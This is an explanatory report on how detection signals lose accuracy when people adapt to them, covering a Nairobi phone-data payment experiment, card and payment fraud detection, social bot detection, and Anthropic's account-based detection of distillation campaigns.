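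Björkegren and colleagues judged accuracy by comparing what the app paid each person with what it should have paid given the person's true characteristic. The table shows the typical error (the square root of the average squared difference) across eight characteristics.

| | Rule hidden | Rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Manipulation-aware rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

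Once disclosed, the standard rule performed 23% worse than when it was hidden (standard error 5.9 percentage points). The disclosed manipulation-aware rule performed 9.3% worse than the hidden standard rule (standard error 4.2 points). Both comparisons are meant to show what an institution would lose by switching from a secret standard rule to an open rule of either kind. Compared with its own hidden version, the disclosed manipulation-aware rule performed about 11% worse.

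When both rules were disclosed, the manipulation-aware rule's typical error was $0.51 lower than the other rule's (*p* = 0.021). When both were hidden, the gap was only $0.07 (*p* = 0.089). This fits the theory, because people who do not know the rule have little idea which way to shift their behavior.

The model was better at choosing rules than at forecasting their errors. It predicted a typical error of $4.02 for the disclosed manipulation-aware rule, close to the actual $4.13, but $7.78 for the disclosed standard rule, far above the actual $4.64. Including unexplained differences in ability made the model much better at ranking the disclosed rules by accuracy. When Björkegren and colleagues left those differences out, it ranked the rules about as badly as a model that assumed no manipulation.

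### How much accuracy there was to lose

The results for income alone are much weaker than the pooled results. Disclosure raised the standard rule's error from $3.55 to $3.68, and switching to the manipulation-aware rule brought it down to $3.48. Each figure comes from 90 or fewer weekly observations, and both differences could be due to chance.

Phone habits were also a poor sign of income before anyone had a reason to change them. In the researchers' regression, ten habits together explained 2.6% of the variation in income. If the app had ignored phones and paid everyone the same amount, its typical error would have been roughly $3.62, compared with $3.57 for the standard rule in control weeks. Manipulation therefore could not have removed much information about income. Björkegren and colleagues attribute the weak prediction to having observed a small, fairly similar group of users for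 a short time. Other researchers have predicted wealth and loan repayment from phone records, so the result does not show that phone data are useless to lenders.

Most of the 23% must therefore come from the other characteristics. Three of these were largely about phone use: how many texts a person had sent in the first week, how active they had been on the phone, and how many people they had called and texted. Phone data presumably predict these better than they predict income, so the rules give phone behaviour larger weights and people gain more by changing it. The researchers also favoured characteristics for which the two kinds of rule differed clearly, which they acknowledge tends to select rules that are sensitive to manipulation. The 23% is evidence that disclosing a rule can do substantial damage, but it does not estimate the damage for a typical rule.

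The measure of error also combines the two kinds of damage in the example. It rises both when the app overpays everyone by the same amount and when people who deserve different payments become indistinguishable. A new constant would fix only the first, and the published averages do not separate the two.

The incentives were small. Average weekly payments were close to the size of a typical digital loan in Kenya at the time, about $4.80, but participants could influence only part of the payment. Someone who made 14 extra calls under the standard income rule earned about 9 cents for them. A lender whose data predicted repayment well would give the data more weight, so its customers would have more reason to adapt. But they would also find it harder, because few lenders give customers the exact formula and a calculator.

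Participants also had little time to learn, because each offer lasted less than a week, whereas the fraudster in the news report had months. Many participants dropped out, and about 970 were still active in early January 2020. The analysis covers only the weeks in which a person accepted the offer and uploaded their data. People had to accept before they saw the details, so they could not choose their weeks based on the rule, but they could still fail to upload afterwards. The people who remained may also have been unusually interested in the payments.

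### Estimating costs without an experiment

An institution that wanted to copy this method would first have to pay people to change their habits. The researchers spent 19 weeks on the control and single-habit stages and still estimated the costs of changing only a small fraction of the 1,000 measures. These costs can also change. If a phone company started offering free calls, the estimates for calls would be out of date.

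They therefore tried a cheaper method, a survey of 171 people, mostly online workers in the United States. Respondents read, for example, that a typical person sends 55 texts a week, and guessed how many that person would send if paid two cents for each. The costs implied by their guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the costs from the experiment. Even so, rough guesses could be useful. The researchers used their model to simulate how disclosed rules for income would perform:

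| Disclosed rule for income | Simulated typical error |
|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.88 |
| Standard rule restricted to the costlier half of the habits | $3.60 |
| Manipulation-aware rule with costs from the survey | $3.64 |
| Manipulation-aware rule with costs from the experiment | $3.59 |

Most of the simulated gain came from moving weight away from the habits that are easiest to change, which an institution could do with only a rough ranking of how hard each habit is to change. For intelligence, neither the survey costs nor the restriction reduced the error, and the experimental costs reduced it by about one cent. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that precise costs may not be essential as long as a rule avoids the habits that are easiest to manipulate. The income simulation is weak support for this, because all three alternatives to the standard rule do about as well as paying everyone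 the same amount.

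## Signs of card and payment fraud

In the Nairobi experiment, the researchers knew each participant's true income, so they could tell at once how far the app's payments were off. A bank that screens card payments must decide in a fraction of a second and may not learn for weeks whether it was right. Banks have far more data than a welfare office, but when they block a payment, they sometimes never learn whether it was fraudulent.

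### The path of a card payment

*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a typical system, based on the one the researchers' industrial partner runs. When someone tries to pay, software first checks the PIN (if the card has a chip), the balance, the spending limit and whether the card is active. Blocking rules then refuse payments that are clearly suspicious. Investigators write these rules by hand and keep them secret, but the paper gives an invented example that refuses any internet payment to an unsecured website. The rules must run in real time, so they use only the few facts that come with the payment, such as the amount, the shop and the time.

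A payment that passes these checks goes through, and the system then examines it more closely. It adds features from the customer's history, such as average spending, the number of payments that day and the location of the last purchase. A €400 purchase is unremarkable for many customers but odd for someone who never spends more than €50. Some scores come from additional handwritten rules, such as one that might give a very high score to a payment made less than an hour after one on another continent. Others come from a statistical model that estimates the probability of fraud from past payments whose outcome is known.

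Investigators phone the cardholders whose payments score highest, but they have time for only a few. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues assume 100 cards a day, a figure they agreed with their partner. Their data for late 2013 contain about 160,000 payments a day, of which about 300 were fraudulent. The most useful measure of such a system is therefore its precision among the highest-scoring payments. If too many of these are genuine, investigators may start to ignore the alerts.

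### Late labels

A label records whether a payment was fraudulent. Investigators produce some labels within a day by phoning cardholders, and they usually check all the recent payments on a compromised card. Other labels come from customers who dispute a strange payment on their statement. If nobody disputes a payment within a set period, the system counts it as genuine, so a fraud that the cardholder overlooks enters the training data labeled as genuine.

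*Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes fraud detection for online sellers, based on experience at Microsoft. A human reviewer there decides within minutes or hours, but notice of a customer's dispute can take weeks or months to reach the seller.

Investigators label a few card payments quickly, and the labels for the rest arrive much later. Most earlier research had assumed that the correct label for every payment was available almost immediately. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) believed that their paper, *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*, was the first to model the actual timing. They used 21.8 million payments by European cardholders from September 2013 to January 2014, and another 7.6 million from 2014. They replayed the payments day by day, retrained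 their models daily, and released investigators' labels at once and all other labels after seven days.

They argued that the two kinds of label should train separate models. Investigators' labels are more recent and contain a much larger share of frauds, often half or more, compared with about 0.2% of all payments. Most importantly, they cover only payments the system had already flagged as suspicious. A model trained on them becomes good at telling frauds from genuine payments that look like frauds, while one trained on the late labels becomes good at telling frauds from ordinary shopping. If one model uses both, the 700 payments investigated in a week have little influence among about 2.5 million others.

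The researchers therefore trained one model on each kind of label and averaged the results:

score = ½ × (probability of fraud from investigators' labels) + ½ × (probability of fraud from late labels)

In the 2013 data, 70% of the alerts from this combination were frauds, compared with 56% when a single model used all the labels. In the 2014 data the figures were 66% and 56%.

The 2017 study repeated the test and added 54.8 million payments from August 2014 to May 2015. It also counted fraudulent cards, because a thief often uses a card several times and one phone call deals with all of those payments. The table gives the averages for the larger dataset.

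| Labels used for training | Frauds among alerted payments | Fraudulent cards per 100 checked |
|---|---|---|
| Late labels only | 57% | 25 |
| Both kinds in one model | 61% | 25 |
| Investigators' labels only | 73% | 32 |
| Separate models, averaged | 77% | 37 |
| All labels from the past week, without delay (hypothetical) | 63% | 30 |

Only about one payment in 400 in these data was fraudulent, so a precision of 77% requires a likelihood ratio of roughly 1,400. The signs are therefore strong, at least at the very top of the ranking.

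The hypothetical model with immediate labels found 30 fraudulent cards in every 100, and the model with late labels found 25, so a week's delay meant finding roughly five fewer. The model trained only on investigators' labels found more than either, despite having far fewer examples. It was much worse at ranking all the day's payments, as one would expect, because its training data included very few ordinary ones.

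High precision did not mean high recall. In the 2013 data, with labels arriving 15 days late, the best method missed more than half of the fraudulent cards on average, even with 300 checks a day.

A standard correction for biased selection of training data is to give less weight to the kinds of cases that are overrepresented. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues applied it to the investigators' labels, and precision fell from 73% to 68% in the larger dataset and from 73% to 59% in the 2013 data. They explain that the overrepresented payments are the ones that look most like fraud, so the correction gives less weight to the cases that matter most for choosing alerts. The corrected model also used a different version of the algorithm, which may account for part of the fall. The correction did work when the researchers instead selected only payments over €500.

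All of these experiments replayed old payments. The fraudsters in the data had faced the company's real system, not the models under test, so the results show how well each method handles late labels but not how fraudsters would have responded to it.

### What blocking hides

When a bank refuses a payment, no money moves and the cardholder has nothing to dispute, so the bank may never get a label showing whether it stopped a thief or a customer. Genuine customers can complain, but many will pay another way. Mao and colleagues warn that a system's automatic refusals are doubtful evidence of fraud.

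Blocking payments that show a sign of fraud can hide a fall in the sign's precision, which is the share of those payments that are fraudulent. Suppose that 1,000 payments a month show a certain sign, and 400 of them are fraudulent. The bank learns this from disputes and starts to block every payment with the sign. Most of the fraudsters then stop showing it, and a year later the sign appears on 600 genuine payments a month and only 50 fraudulent ones. Precision has fallen from 40% to 8%. But if only 100 of the 600 genuine customers complain, the bank records 100 mistakes among 650 blocked payments, an apparent precision of 85%.

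If the bank leaves blocked payments out of its training data, a retrained model would have no recent examples of fraud with the sign that triggered the blocking. The model might then give the sign no weight, even if fraudsters would return to it as soon as the blocking stopped. The data in the studies by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues have this gap, because they contain only payments that the system had allowed. To fill it, a bank would have to let through a few suspicious payments at random. The section on detection discusses such tests.

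In *Assessment of catastrophic forgetting in continual credit card fraud detection*, Lebichot, Siblini and colleagues (2024) study a related problem using more than 50 million online card payments. If a company keeps updating a neural network with new payments, the network tends to lose patterns that have not appeared for a long time. This especially affects fraud detection, where important events such as holidays and data leaks are rare or irregular. Replaying old payments during training would help, but European data protection law limits how long companies can store them.

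Blocking also makes the industry's success hard to measure. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, says the industry stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2025. That figure is the £1.68 billion of prevented fraud divided by the sum of prevented fraud and the £703 million that criminals took. The losses come from confirmed cases, but the prevented amount depends on banks' judgements about payments that never happened. Any genuine payment they wrongly count as attempted fraud inflates the success rate.

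### After chip cards

Criminals used to copy the magnetic stripe of a card, often with a device hidden in a cash machine, and put the data on a fake card. Chips made this much harder. UK Finance reports that counterfeit fraud has fallen since 2008 and attributes the fall to chips, first in Britain and then in other countries. Fake cards now turn up mostly in places that still accept the stripe. But online and telephone purchases don't use the chip, so a thief needs only the card's details.

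| UK-issued cards | Losses, 2016 | Losses, 2025 | Cases, 2016 | Cases, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit | £36.9m | £4.7m | 108,597 | 18,477 |
| Lost or stolen | £96.3m | £109.8m | 231,164 | 449,189 |
| Online, telephone and mail order | £432.3m | £423.5m | 1,437,832 | 3,196,962 |

Losses from counterfeit cards fell by 87%. Cases involving lost or stolen cards nearly doubled, which makes sense because a thief with the real card also has its chip. Online, telephone and mail-order cases more than doubled.

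These figures cover only the end of the move away from counterfeit cards. Remote purchases already made up 70% of card fraud losses in 2016, and their share in 2025 was 71%. The total also needs to be compared with card use, which grew. Fraud fell from 8.4p to 5.7p per £100 spent on cards over the same period, so fraudsters did not fully replace what they lost by moving elsewhere.

Banks have since added a check for remote purchases, often a one-time passcode sent to the customer's phone. The passcode is itself a proxy, since knowing it suggests that the person paying is the cardholder. UK Finance reports that criminals now trick customers into reading out the codes, then use them to make a purchase or add the card to a digital wallet on another phone. It still credits the checks with reducing the average loss per remote-purchase fraud, which fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025. The passcode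 has become a weaker sign of a genuine customer, but it makes fraud take more effort because someone now has to deceive each victim.

### When the customer makes the payment

A more serious problem is that criminals also persuade customers to send the money themselves, which the British industry calls authorised push payment fraud. The victim may be paying for a holiday flat that does not exist or moving savings into a fictitious fund. The payment comes from the customer's own phone, in the usual place, with the correct passcode, so checking for signs of a stranger using the account does not detect the fraud.

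The table shows UK Finance's figures for all payment fraud, with the latest half-year from Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

| | Unauthorised fraud | Payments by tricked customers | Tricked customers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £783.8m | £420.7m | 35% |
| 2021 | £730.4m | £583.2m | 44% |
| 2022 | £726.9m | £485.2m | 40% |
| 2023 | £708.7m | £459.7m | 39% |
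| 2024 | £744.2m | £484.0m | 39% |
| 2025 | £703.4m | £576.4m | 45% |
| January–June 2026 | £343.5m | £316.0m | 48% |

The trend is upward but uneven. Losses from customers being tricked peaked during the pandemic in 2021, fell for two years and then rose again. There are no comparable figures from before 2020.

Some of the recent rise may come from better reporting. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of these scams, up to £85,000, which gives people a stronger reason to come forward. According to the UK payments regulator (PSR, 2026), victims made about 438,300 claims in the first 18 months, and firms repaid 88% of the money lost in the cases the rules cover.

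The kinds of scam have changed too. In 2020, more than half of the losses came from scams in which the victim meant to pay someone real, such as a solicitor or their own bank, but a criminal substituted another account. By 2025 the share was under a quarter. Banks now check whether the name a customer enters matches the account, and they show warnings before a payment. UK Finance thinks these measures help against substitution. They help much less when the victim trusts the person they are paying. Losses from purchase, investment, romance and advance fee scams rose by 35% in 2025, to £437 million.

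Fraudsters can also avoid amounts that look unusual. Investment scams often begin with small payments, and each one makes a larger payment look less unusual for the customer. Romance scams involved an average of 9.7 payments per case in 2025.

These scams also make the labels less reliable. A cardholder who gets a call from an investigator about a stolen card will usually give the right answer, but a victim who still trusts the scammer will say the payment is genuine. UK Finance notes that people can take years to realise that an investment or a romance was a scam, and it records the loss only when someone confirms the fraud, so many of the cases in the 2025 figures began earlier. The seven-day delay that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues assumed, and Lebichot and colleagues reused, would be far too short for these cases.

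Bank transfers in Europe have a similar problem. The banking regulator EBA (2025) and the European Central Bank put payment fraud in the European Economic Area at €4.2 billion in 2024, up from €3.5 billion a year earlier. Since 2020, European law has required strong customer authentication, which confirms the payer's identity in two independent ways, for many electronic payments. The two institutions conclude that it still works against the frauds it was designed to stop, especially on cards, but that criminals increasingly manipulate customers into authenticating fraudulent payments. Such manipulation accounted for more than half the value of fraudulent transfers, according to Payment Expert's *Credit transfer fraud losses hit 2.5bn* (2025). Customers bore about 85% of the losses on transfers.

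Most card fraud still consists of payments made by strangers. In Cyprus, 97% of card fraud involved payments the customer had not authorised, while 59% of fraudulent transfers involved manipulation of the payer, according to central bank figures in Cyprus Mail's *Card fraud drives surge in Cyprus payment scams* (2026). Across the European Economic Area, card fraud losses grew by 29% in 2024, compared with 16% for transfers. The older signs are still useful, but they cover a shrinking share of British fraud. If a bank tested them only on payments made by strangers, their precision and recall could stay the same while the bank's recall across all fraud fell.

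### Fraudsters or customers?

Precision can fall by the same amount whether targets stop showing a sign or non-targets start showing it, as in the worked example in the first section. For a bank, only the first change is likely to be adaptation. Fraudsters may stop buying expensive electronics to avoid detection, while honest customers may buy more of them because Christmas is coming.

Mao and colleagues describe how to separate the possibilities in principle. The mix of payments a system receives depends on the share that is fraudulent, what fraudulent payments look like and what genuine payments look like. With good labels, a company could track each of these over time. Mao and colleagues use such measures as extra inputs to keep a model accurate, rather than to explain why it was losing accuracy. The measures also would not show why fraudsters changed their behaviour. Fraudsters may start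 buying a different product because a rule blocks the old one, or because the new one is popular and easy to resell, and the payments would look the same in both cases.

The card studies don't separate the causes either. In the 2015 study, precision dropped sharply in December 2013. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues attributed this to customers' behaviour before Christmas, which is plausible, but they did not test it. In a later study, they found that precision also rises and falls with the number of fraudulent cards in use. It peaked in February 2015, when there were most, and was lowest in October 2014, when there were fewest. A drop in precision caused by a change in the base rate of fraud could therefore be mistaken for the effect of a change in people's habits.

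They did measure the combined effect of all the changes. With labels 15 days late, a model trained once and never updated found 23 fraudulent cards per 100 checks in the larger dataset. A model retrained daily on the late labels found 24, and one with immediate labels found 31. (One sentence in the article has the model without updates beating the retrained one, but the reported averages show the opposite.) In the 2013 data, the three figures were 20, 24 and 27. At least in the larger dataset, most of the benefit of retraining came from the newest labels, so many useful patterns may have lasted only days or weeks. Either short bursts of fraud or short-lived shopping trends would produce this result.

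The researchers also spliced together months from different times of year to create sudden changes. The share of checked cards that were fraudulent fell by 7.7% on average for the combined model and by 12.5% for the one trained on late labels. The combined model performed better under these changes, but splicing changes customers' habits, fraudsters' tactics and the fraud rate all at once, so the declines can't be attributed to fraudsters' tactics alone.

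Official statistics need the same caution. Annual losses from fraud through mobile banking apps in Britain rose from £5.7 million in 2016 to £43.9 million in 2025, while losses through internet banking fell from £101.8 million to £52.6 million. UK Finance points out that customers have moved from websites to apps and that fraud has largely followed them, so the figures alone don't show that security on the older channel drove criminals to the newer one. The growth of online shopping presumably explains some of the increase in remote card fraud too.

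Honest customers do not make counterfeit cards, so their habits are a much weaker explanation for the fall in those cards. In the European data, the rate of card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law does not require strong authentication and sellers often do not use it. Both rates cover the same period, so a change in shopping habits cannot explain the gap. But sellers outside the area may have been riskier before the authentication rule existed, so the gap does not measure how much fraud the rule pushed towards them.

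## Account features that mark fake or barred users

Banks judge individual payments, whereas social networks and other online services mostly judge accounts. Some of these accounts are fake, meaning they do not represent the person or organisation they claim to. A fake account run by software is usually called a bot. Other accounts belong to real people or companies that the service's rules exclude, for example because of where they are based. On social networks, fake accounts generate the vast majority of harmful actions and content, according to *Evaluating Changes to Fake Account Verification Systems* (Kozlov, Yuen and colleagues, 2020).

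A service cannot see who is behind an account, so it looks at the account's age, followers, posting rhythm, location, payment details and links to other accounts.

### What each feature costs to change

Yang, Harkreader and Gu (2013), in *Empirical Evaluation and New Design for Fighting Evolving Twitter Spammers*, tried to rank such features by how well they would withstand adaptation. They defined the robustness of a feature *F* as

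*R*(*F*) = *C*(*F*) − *P*(*F*)

where *C* is what it costs a spammer to avoid detection on that feature and *P* is the profit from the spam that then gets through. They rated 15 of 25 features as low in robustness, six as medium and four as high. Three of the four describe an account's position among other accounts, and the fourth is its age.

Unlike the researchers in Nairobi, Yang and colleagues reasoned about most of these costs instead of measuring them, but they found some prices. Eight websites sold Twitter followers for between 0.5 and 4.9 cents each. Nobody can change an account's creation date, but people sell old accounts, and the bid for one with about 1,390 followers was $1,550. That many followers would have cost at most about $68 on the eight websites, so most of the bid was for something else, such as the account's history.

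The table ranks the main features from cheapest to most expensive to change. The rankings of location and payment details are judgements based on the AI company reports discussed below, which contain no prices.

| Feature | Manipulation cost | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Posting rhythm | Close to zero | The account holder controls it completely |
| Number of followers | A few cents each or less | Followers are for sale |
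| Apparent location | Low | One reseller can disguise it for thousands of accounts |
| Payment details | Moderate | A genuine card belongs to someone whom a bank has checked |
| Age of the account | High | It takes years of waiting or the purchase of an old account |
| Behaviour of linked accounts | Highest | It depends on what other people do |

### Spammers with many followers

Yang and colleagues collected about 486,000 Twitter accounts and 14.4 million tweets. To identify spammers, they looked for accounts that often linked to malicious or phishing websites and then read the tweets themselves, which left 2,060 spammers. They rebuilt four earlier detectors and tested them on these spammers and 20,000 accounts that had posted no such links. The best detector found 78% of the spammers, and the worst found 61%.

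The spammers that the detectors missed had more followers and tweets than other spammers, which Yang and colleagues took as a sign that spammers had adapted. This is weak evidence, because a detector that looks for accounts with few followers will always miss spammers who have many, however they got them. A market in followers shows that spammers could afford to adapt, but only a comparison over time could show how much they did.

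Adding features that are harder to change helped. With ten new features, most of them about an account's neighbours or its use of automation, recall rose from 74% to 85%, and the share of ordinary accounts wrongly flagged fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. Yang and colleagues then ran a version of their detector on 3,500 randomly chosen accounts. It flagged 70, of which 37 had posted spam and 25 looked like dubious advertisers. The researchers counted both groups as correct, for a precision of 89%. But when they built their training data, they treated advertisers as spammers only if the accounts posted malicious content. By that definition, precision was at most 53%.

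### Bots that people mistook for humans

During a mayoral election in Rome, one candidate hired a marketing firm that used almost 1,000 automated Twitter accounts. Each had a stolen photo, a short biography and thousands of followers, and posted a few harmless tweets a day. Whenever the candidate tweeted, they all retweeted it within minutes. *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2017) studied these accounts and two similar groups, one promoting a mobile app and the other promoting products on Amazon.

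They first checked how many accounts of each kind Twitter had suspended over the years.

| Accounts | Number | Suspended |
|---|---|---|
| Simple bots posting scam links | 100 | 99% |
| Fake followers that the researchers had bought | 3,351 | 73% |
| Spammers from Yang and colleagues' data | 1,000 | 9% |
| Bots promoting the Rome candidate | 994 | 5% |
| Bots promoting the app | 3,457 | 4% |
| Bots promoting Amazon products | 467 | 0% |
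| Genuine accounts | 3,474 | Under 1% |

Twitter had caught the crudest accounts but missed nearly all the newer bots. It had also missed most of the older spammers from Yang's data, so the newer bots' novelty only partly explains its failure.

Human judges also missed most of the newer bots. Cresci and colleagues paid 247 Twitter users to classify about 4,400 accounts. Three people judged each account, and the majority decided. They recognised 91% of the older bots but only 24% of the newer ones, and wrongly called 8% of genuine accounts bots. The likelihood ratio of a "bot" verdict was therefore about 11 for older bots and 3 for newer ones. These figures may somewhat overstate the gap, because the researchers kept only judges who did well on a test that included older bots.

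The researchers then ran several detectors on two samples, each half genuine accounts and half bots. In the last column, the first figure is for the Rome sample and the second for the Amazon sample.

| Method | Recall, Rome bots | Recall, Amazon bots | Genuine accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BotOrNot?, a public service using over 1,000 features | 21% | 95% | 8%, 2% |
| Yang and colleagues' detector | 17% | 41% | 14%, 15% |
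| Clustering on 126 features, mostly of the text | 36% | 31% | 30%, 35% |
| Grouping accounts by their use of links, hashtags, mentions and retweets | 94% | 94% | 6%, 9% |
| "Digital DNA" | 97% | 86% | 2%, 0% |

Digital DNA, a method that members of the same team had developed, represents each account's actions as a string of letters, one for each type of action, and looks for accounts that share an unusually long run of letters. A single bot's string may look like a human's, but hundreds of unrelated accounts are unlikely to share the same long run.

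On its own data, Yang's detector had a likelihood ratio of about 200. The ratio was 2.7 for the Amazon bots and 1.2 for the Rome bots, so a flag on a Rome bot carried almost no information. These ratios are for different targets, since the detector had learned to find accounts that spread dangerous links and the Rome bots spread a politician's tweets. The average Amazon bot also dated from 2011, two years before the full study of the detector appeared, so its makers can hardly have designed it in response. The results show that the old features did not carry over to new kinds of bot, whether or not those features caused the new kinds to appear.

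The results also somewhat overstate how well the group methods work. Cresci and colleagues had identified the bots by comparing accounts' timelines with one another, so their labels favour methods that do the same. Half the accounts in each sample also belonged to a single campaign, and coordinated accounts would be much harder to find among millions of others.

### Accounts with better writing

Language models make it easy to give a bot fluent, varied text. Katyal (2026), in *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection*, asked how much accuracy a detector would lose if text stopped being informative. The study used 2,432 Twitter accounts, 43% of them bots. One detector used only account features, such as age, followers and profile completeness, and another used only the biography and one tweet. Accuracy was the chance that a randomly chosen bot scores higher than a randomly chosen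 human, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

| Detector | Original accounts | After editing the bots' tweets | After shifting the text measures towards human values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Account features only | 0.98 | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The result in the second row follows from the design, since changing the text cannot affect a detector that doesn't use it. The editing was also mild, as a program removed surplus links, hashtags and capital letters, and no language model rewrote anything. The study therefore gives a range for how much worse a text detector might perform, but it does not measure performance on accounts that language models run.

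The 0.98 probably overstates how well the detector works. In the data, 46% of the humans had a verified badge, compared with 1% of the bots, and a typical human had nearly 10,000 followers, so the detector was partly telling celebrities from bots. People had also assigned the labels by looking at the profiles, so the labels were not independent of the features being tested. Katyal notes that platforms now sell verification and that a grey market offers old accounts, which makes two of the strongest signs easier to obtain.

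*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that tests of bot detectors often give inflated results because researchers pick the human accounts at random, and the average human is very different from a bot. It recommends comparing bots with harmless people who post just as often, and warns that detectors often fail as bots' personas change.

### Facebook's use of neighbouring accounts

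Facebook also looked beyond the single account, on a far larger scale. Its engineers used to pick out features such as an account's age, location and number of friends (VentureBeat, 2019), and attackers sometimes adapted to a new detection system within hours. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes a system, DEC, that instead judges an account by what it is connected to.

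DEC uses none of the account's own features. It summarises the features of the friends, groups, devices and internet addresses linked to the account, and then of the things linked to those. For example, an account holder decides how many friend requests to send, but not how many their friends send. Suppose DEC averages some feature over *n* friends, and an attacker controls *m* of them and changes the feature by *d* for each. The average moves by only

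*d* × *m*/*n*

so an attacker who controls one friend in 50 has to make a change 50 times as large as the one they want. DEC calculates more than 20,000 such features for each account. To limit the computing cost, it samples up to 50 neighbours for each feature and draws a new sample every time it re-examines the account.

An attacker could create a cluster of fake accounts that befriend each other. Xu and colleagues argue that the cluster would look suspicious if its accounts had no outside friends, and that if they had some, the calculation would include real people's behaviour. They left out the account's own features partly because these outweighed all the others. An early spam model, for example, relied mainly on whether an account had posted a link, and it flagged almost everyone who had.

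With so many features, the system needed far more labelled examples than human reviewers could supply. The engineers therefore trained it in two stages:

1. A neural network learned from about 32 million accounts that user reports, simple rules or known attacks had marked as abusive, and 260 million that nothing had marked. Spot checks found that 90–95% of these rough labels were correct. The network learned to recognise fake accounts, hijacked accounts, spam and scams together, and in doing so condensed the 20,000 features into 32 numbers.
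2. A second model learned to classify accounts from those 32 numbers, using 240,000 accounts that reviewers had labelled by hand.

Xu and colleagues tested DEC on 60,000 accounts that had passed Facebook's earlier checks, half of them abusive. At 95% precision, it found 50% of the abusive accounts. A version without the second stage found 22%, and a model based on accounts' own behaviour could not reach that precision. In this evenly split sample, 95% precision means a likelihood ratio of 19. If 5% of accounts were abusive, the same threshold would give 50% precision. In live use, DEC's precision stayed above 97% throughout the reported month, so Facebook presumably set a stricter threshold and accepted lower recall.

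To measure DEC's effect, reviewers labelled 20,000 randomly chosen accounts a day and found that 3.8% were abusive on average. Adding back the accounts DEC had caught raised this to 5.2%, so DEC had cut the number of abusive accounts by about 27%. The daily reviews amount to an audit sample, which is a strength. But if attackers replace the accounts they lose, some removed accounts would not have existed at the same time as their replacements, so adding them all back exaggerates the effect. The labels also depend on reviewers, though Facebook's reviewers saw hundreds of signals for each account, many more than the judges in the Twitter study saw.

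DEC's precision and recall held steady over the month, and Xu and colleagues had heard of no attackers adapting to it since its launch. They take this as evidence that its features resist manipulation. But a month is short, and Facebook retrains DEC regularly, which could have hidden some adaptation. They also explain that a small trial cannot show whether attackers will adapt, because attackers have no reason to change their methods while a new detector affects only a few of their accounts. The detector may therefore perform well in the trial and worse after the full launch.

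Simpler signs still catch most abusive accounts. Facebook removed 1.3 billion of them in the last quarter of 2020, most within minutes of registration, according to conference slides by Xu and colleagues. Deep Entity Classification (DEC) handles the remaining accounts, but it has little information about those with few connections. It also classifies users partly by the accounts they are connected to. Users it flags can complete a challenge or ask for a human review.

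### Barred users of AI models

Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, does not sell access to them in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. It also tries to stop competitors from training models on Claude's answers. This kind of training, called distillation, is a standard way to make a smaller model from a larger one. Whether it breaks the rules depends on who is doing it and whether they have permission, and an account shows neither. Fortune (2026) described a long-running debate over where fraud ends and normal industry practice begins.

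In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average. Much of the access came through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the data-collection requests with those of unrelated customers.

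Anthropic identified the companies mainly by features the accounts shared. It cites internet addresses, technical data attached to requests and, for DeepSeek, shared payment methods and synchronised timing. Other companies had seen some of the same activity on their own services. Tens of thousands of nearly identical requests from hundreds of accounts looked suspicious, even though a single request could look harmless.

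The company's next account, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), appeared in September and gave figures for further campaigns.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main groups |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 5,380 in one reseller's network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | No figure |
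| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 273, over ten days |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

The volume of requests from a single account is an unreliable sign of a fake or barred user. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made about 850 requests per account per day, but Xiaomi's made about 13, which would not stand out for a programmer. Location was also unreliable, because most of the accounts in Moonshot's network appeared to be in Singapore or Japan, where Anthropic has many legitimate customers.

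Some of the signs of a legitimate customer were real. According to Anthropic, resellers used access keys stolen from real companies, so the account's age and payment history were those of a genuine customer. Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed on requests from their own users, who thought they were using a Chinese model. These requests looked ordinary because they came from people doing ordinary work. Banks face the same difficulty when a criminal persuades a real customer to make a payment.

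When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first group of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Counting each ban as a success would have given nearly 5,000 successes, even though the copying continued. The company now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together.

The accuracy of these signals is hard to judge. Anthropic expresses high confidence in its attributions, but it does not report how many legitimate customers it banned by mistake, or estimate from a random sample how many campaigns it missed. Anthropic's total also changed between reports. The figure Ofonagoro (2026) reported in June, in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, was less than a fifth of September's, though the two may cover different periods. Anthropic also has a stake in the findings, since it cites the copying as a reason to restrict exports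 of advanced chips to China.

### Identity checks

If account features are too easy to change, a service can ask for proof of identity. Anthropic can require this when an account shows signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check. It had already tightened verification for its student, security research and start-up programmes, which fraudsters exploited most often. Identity checks make each extra account harder to fake, which matters most to someone who needs thousands.

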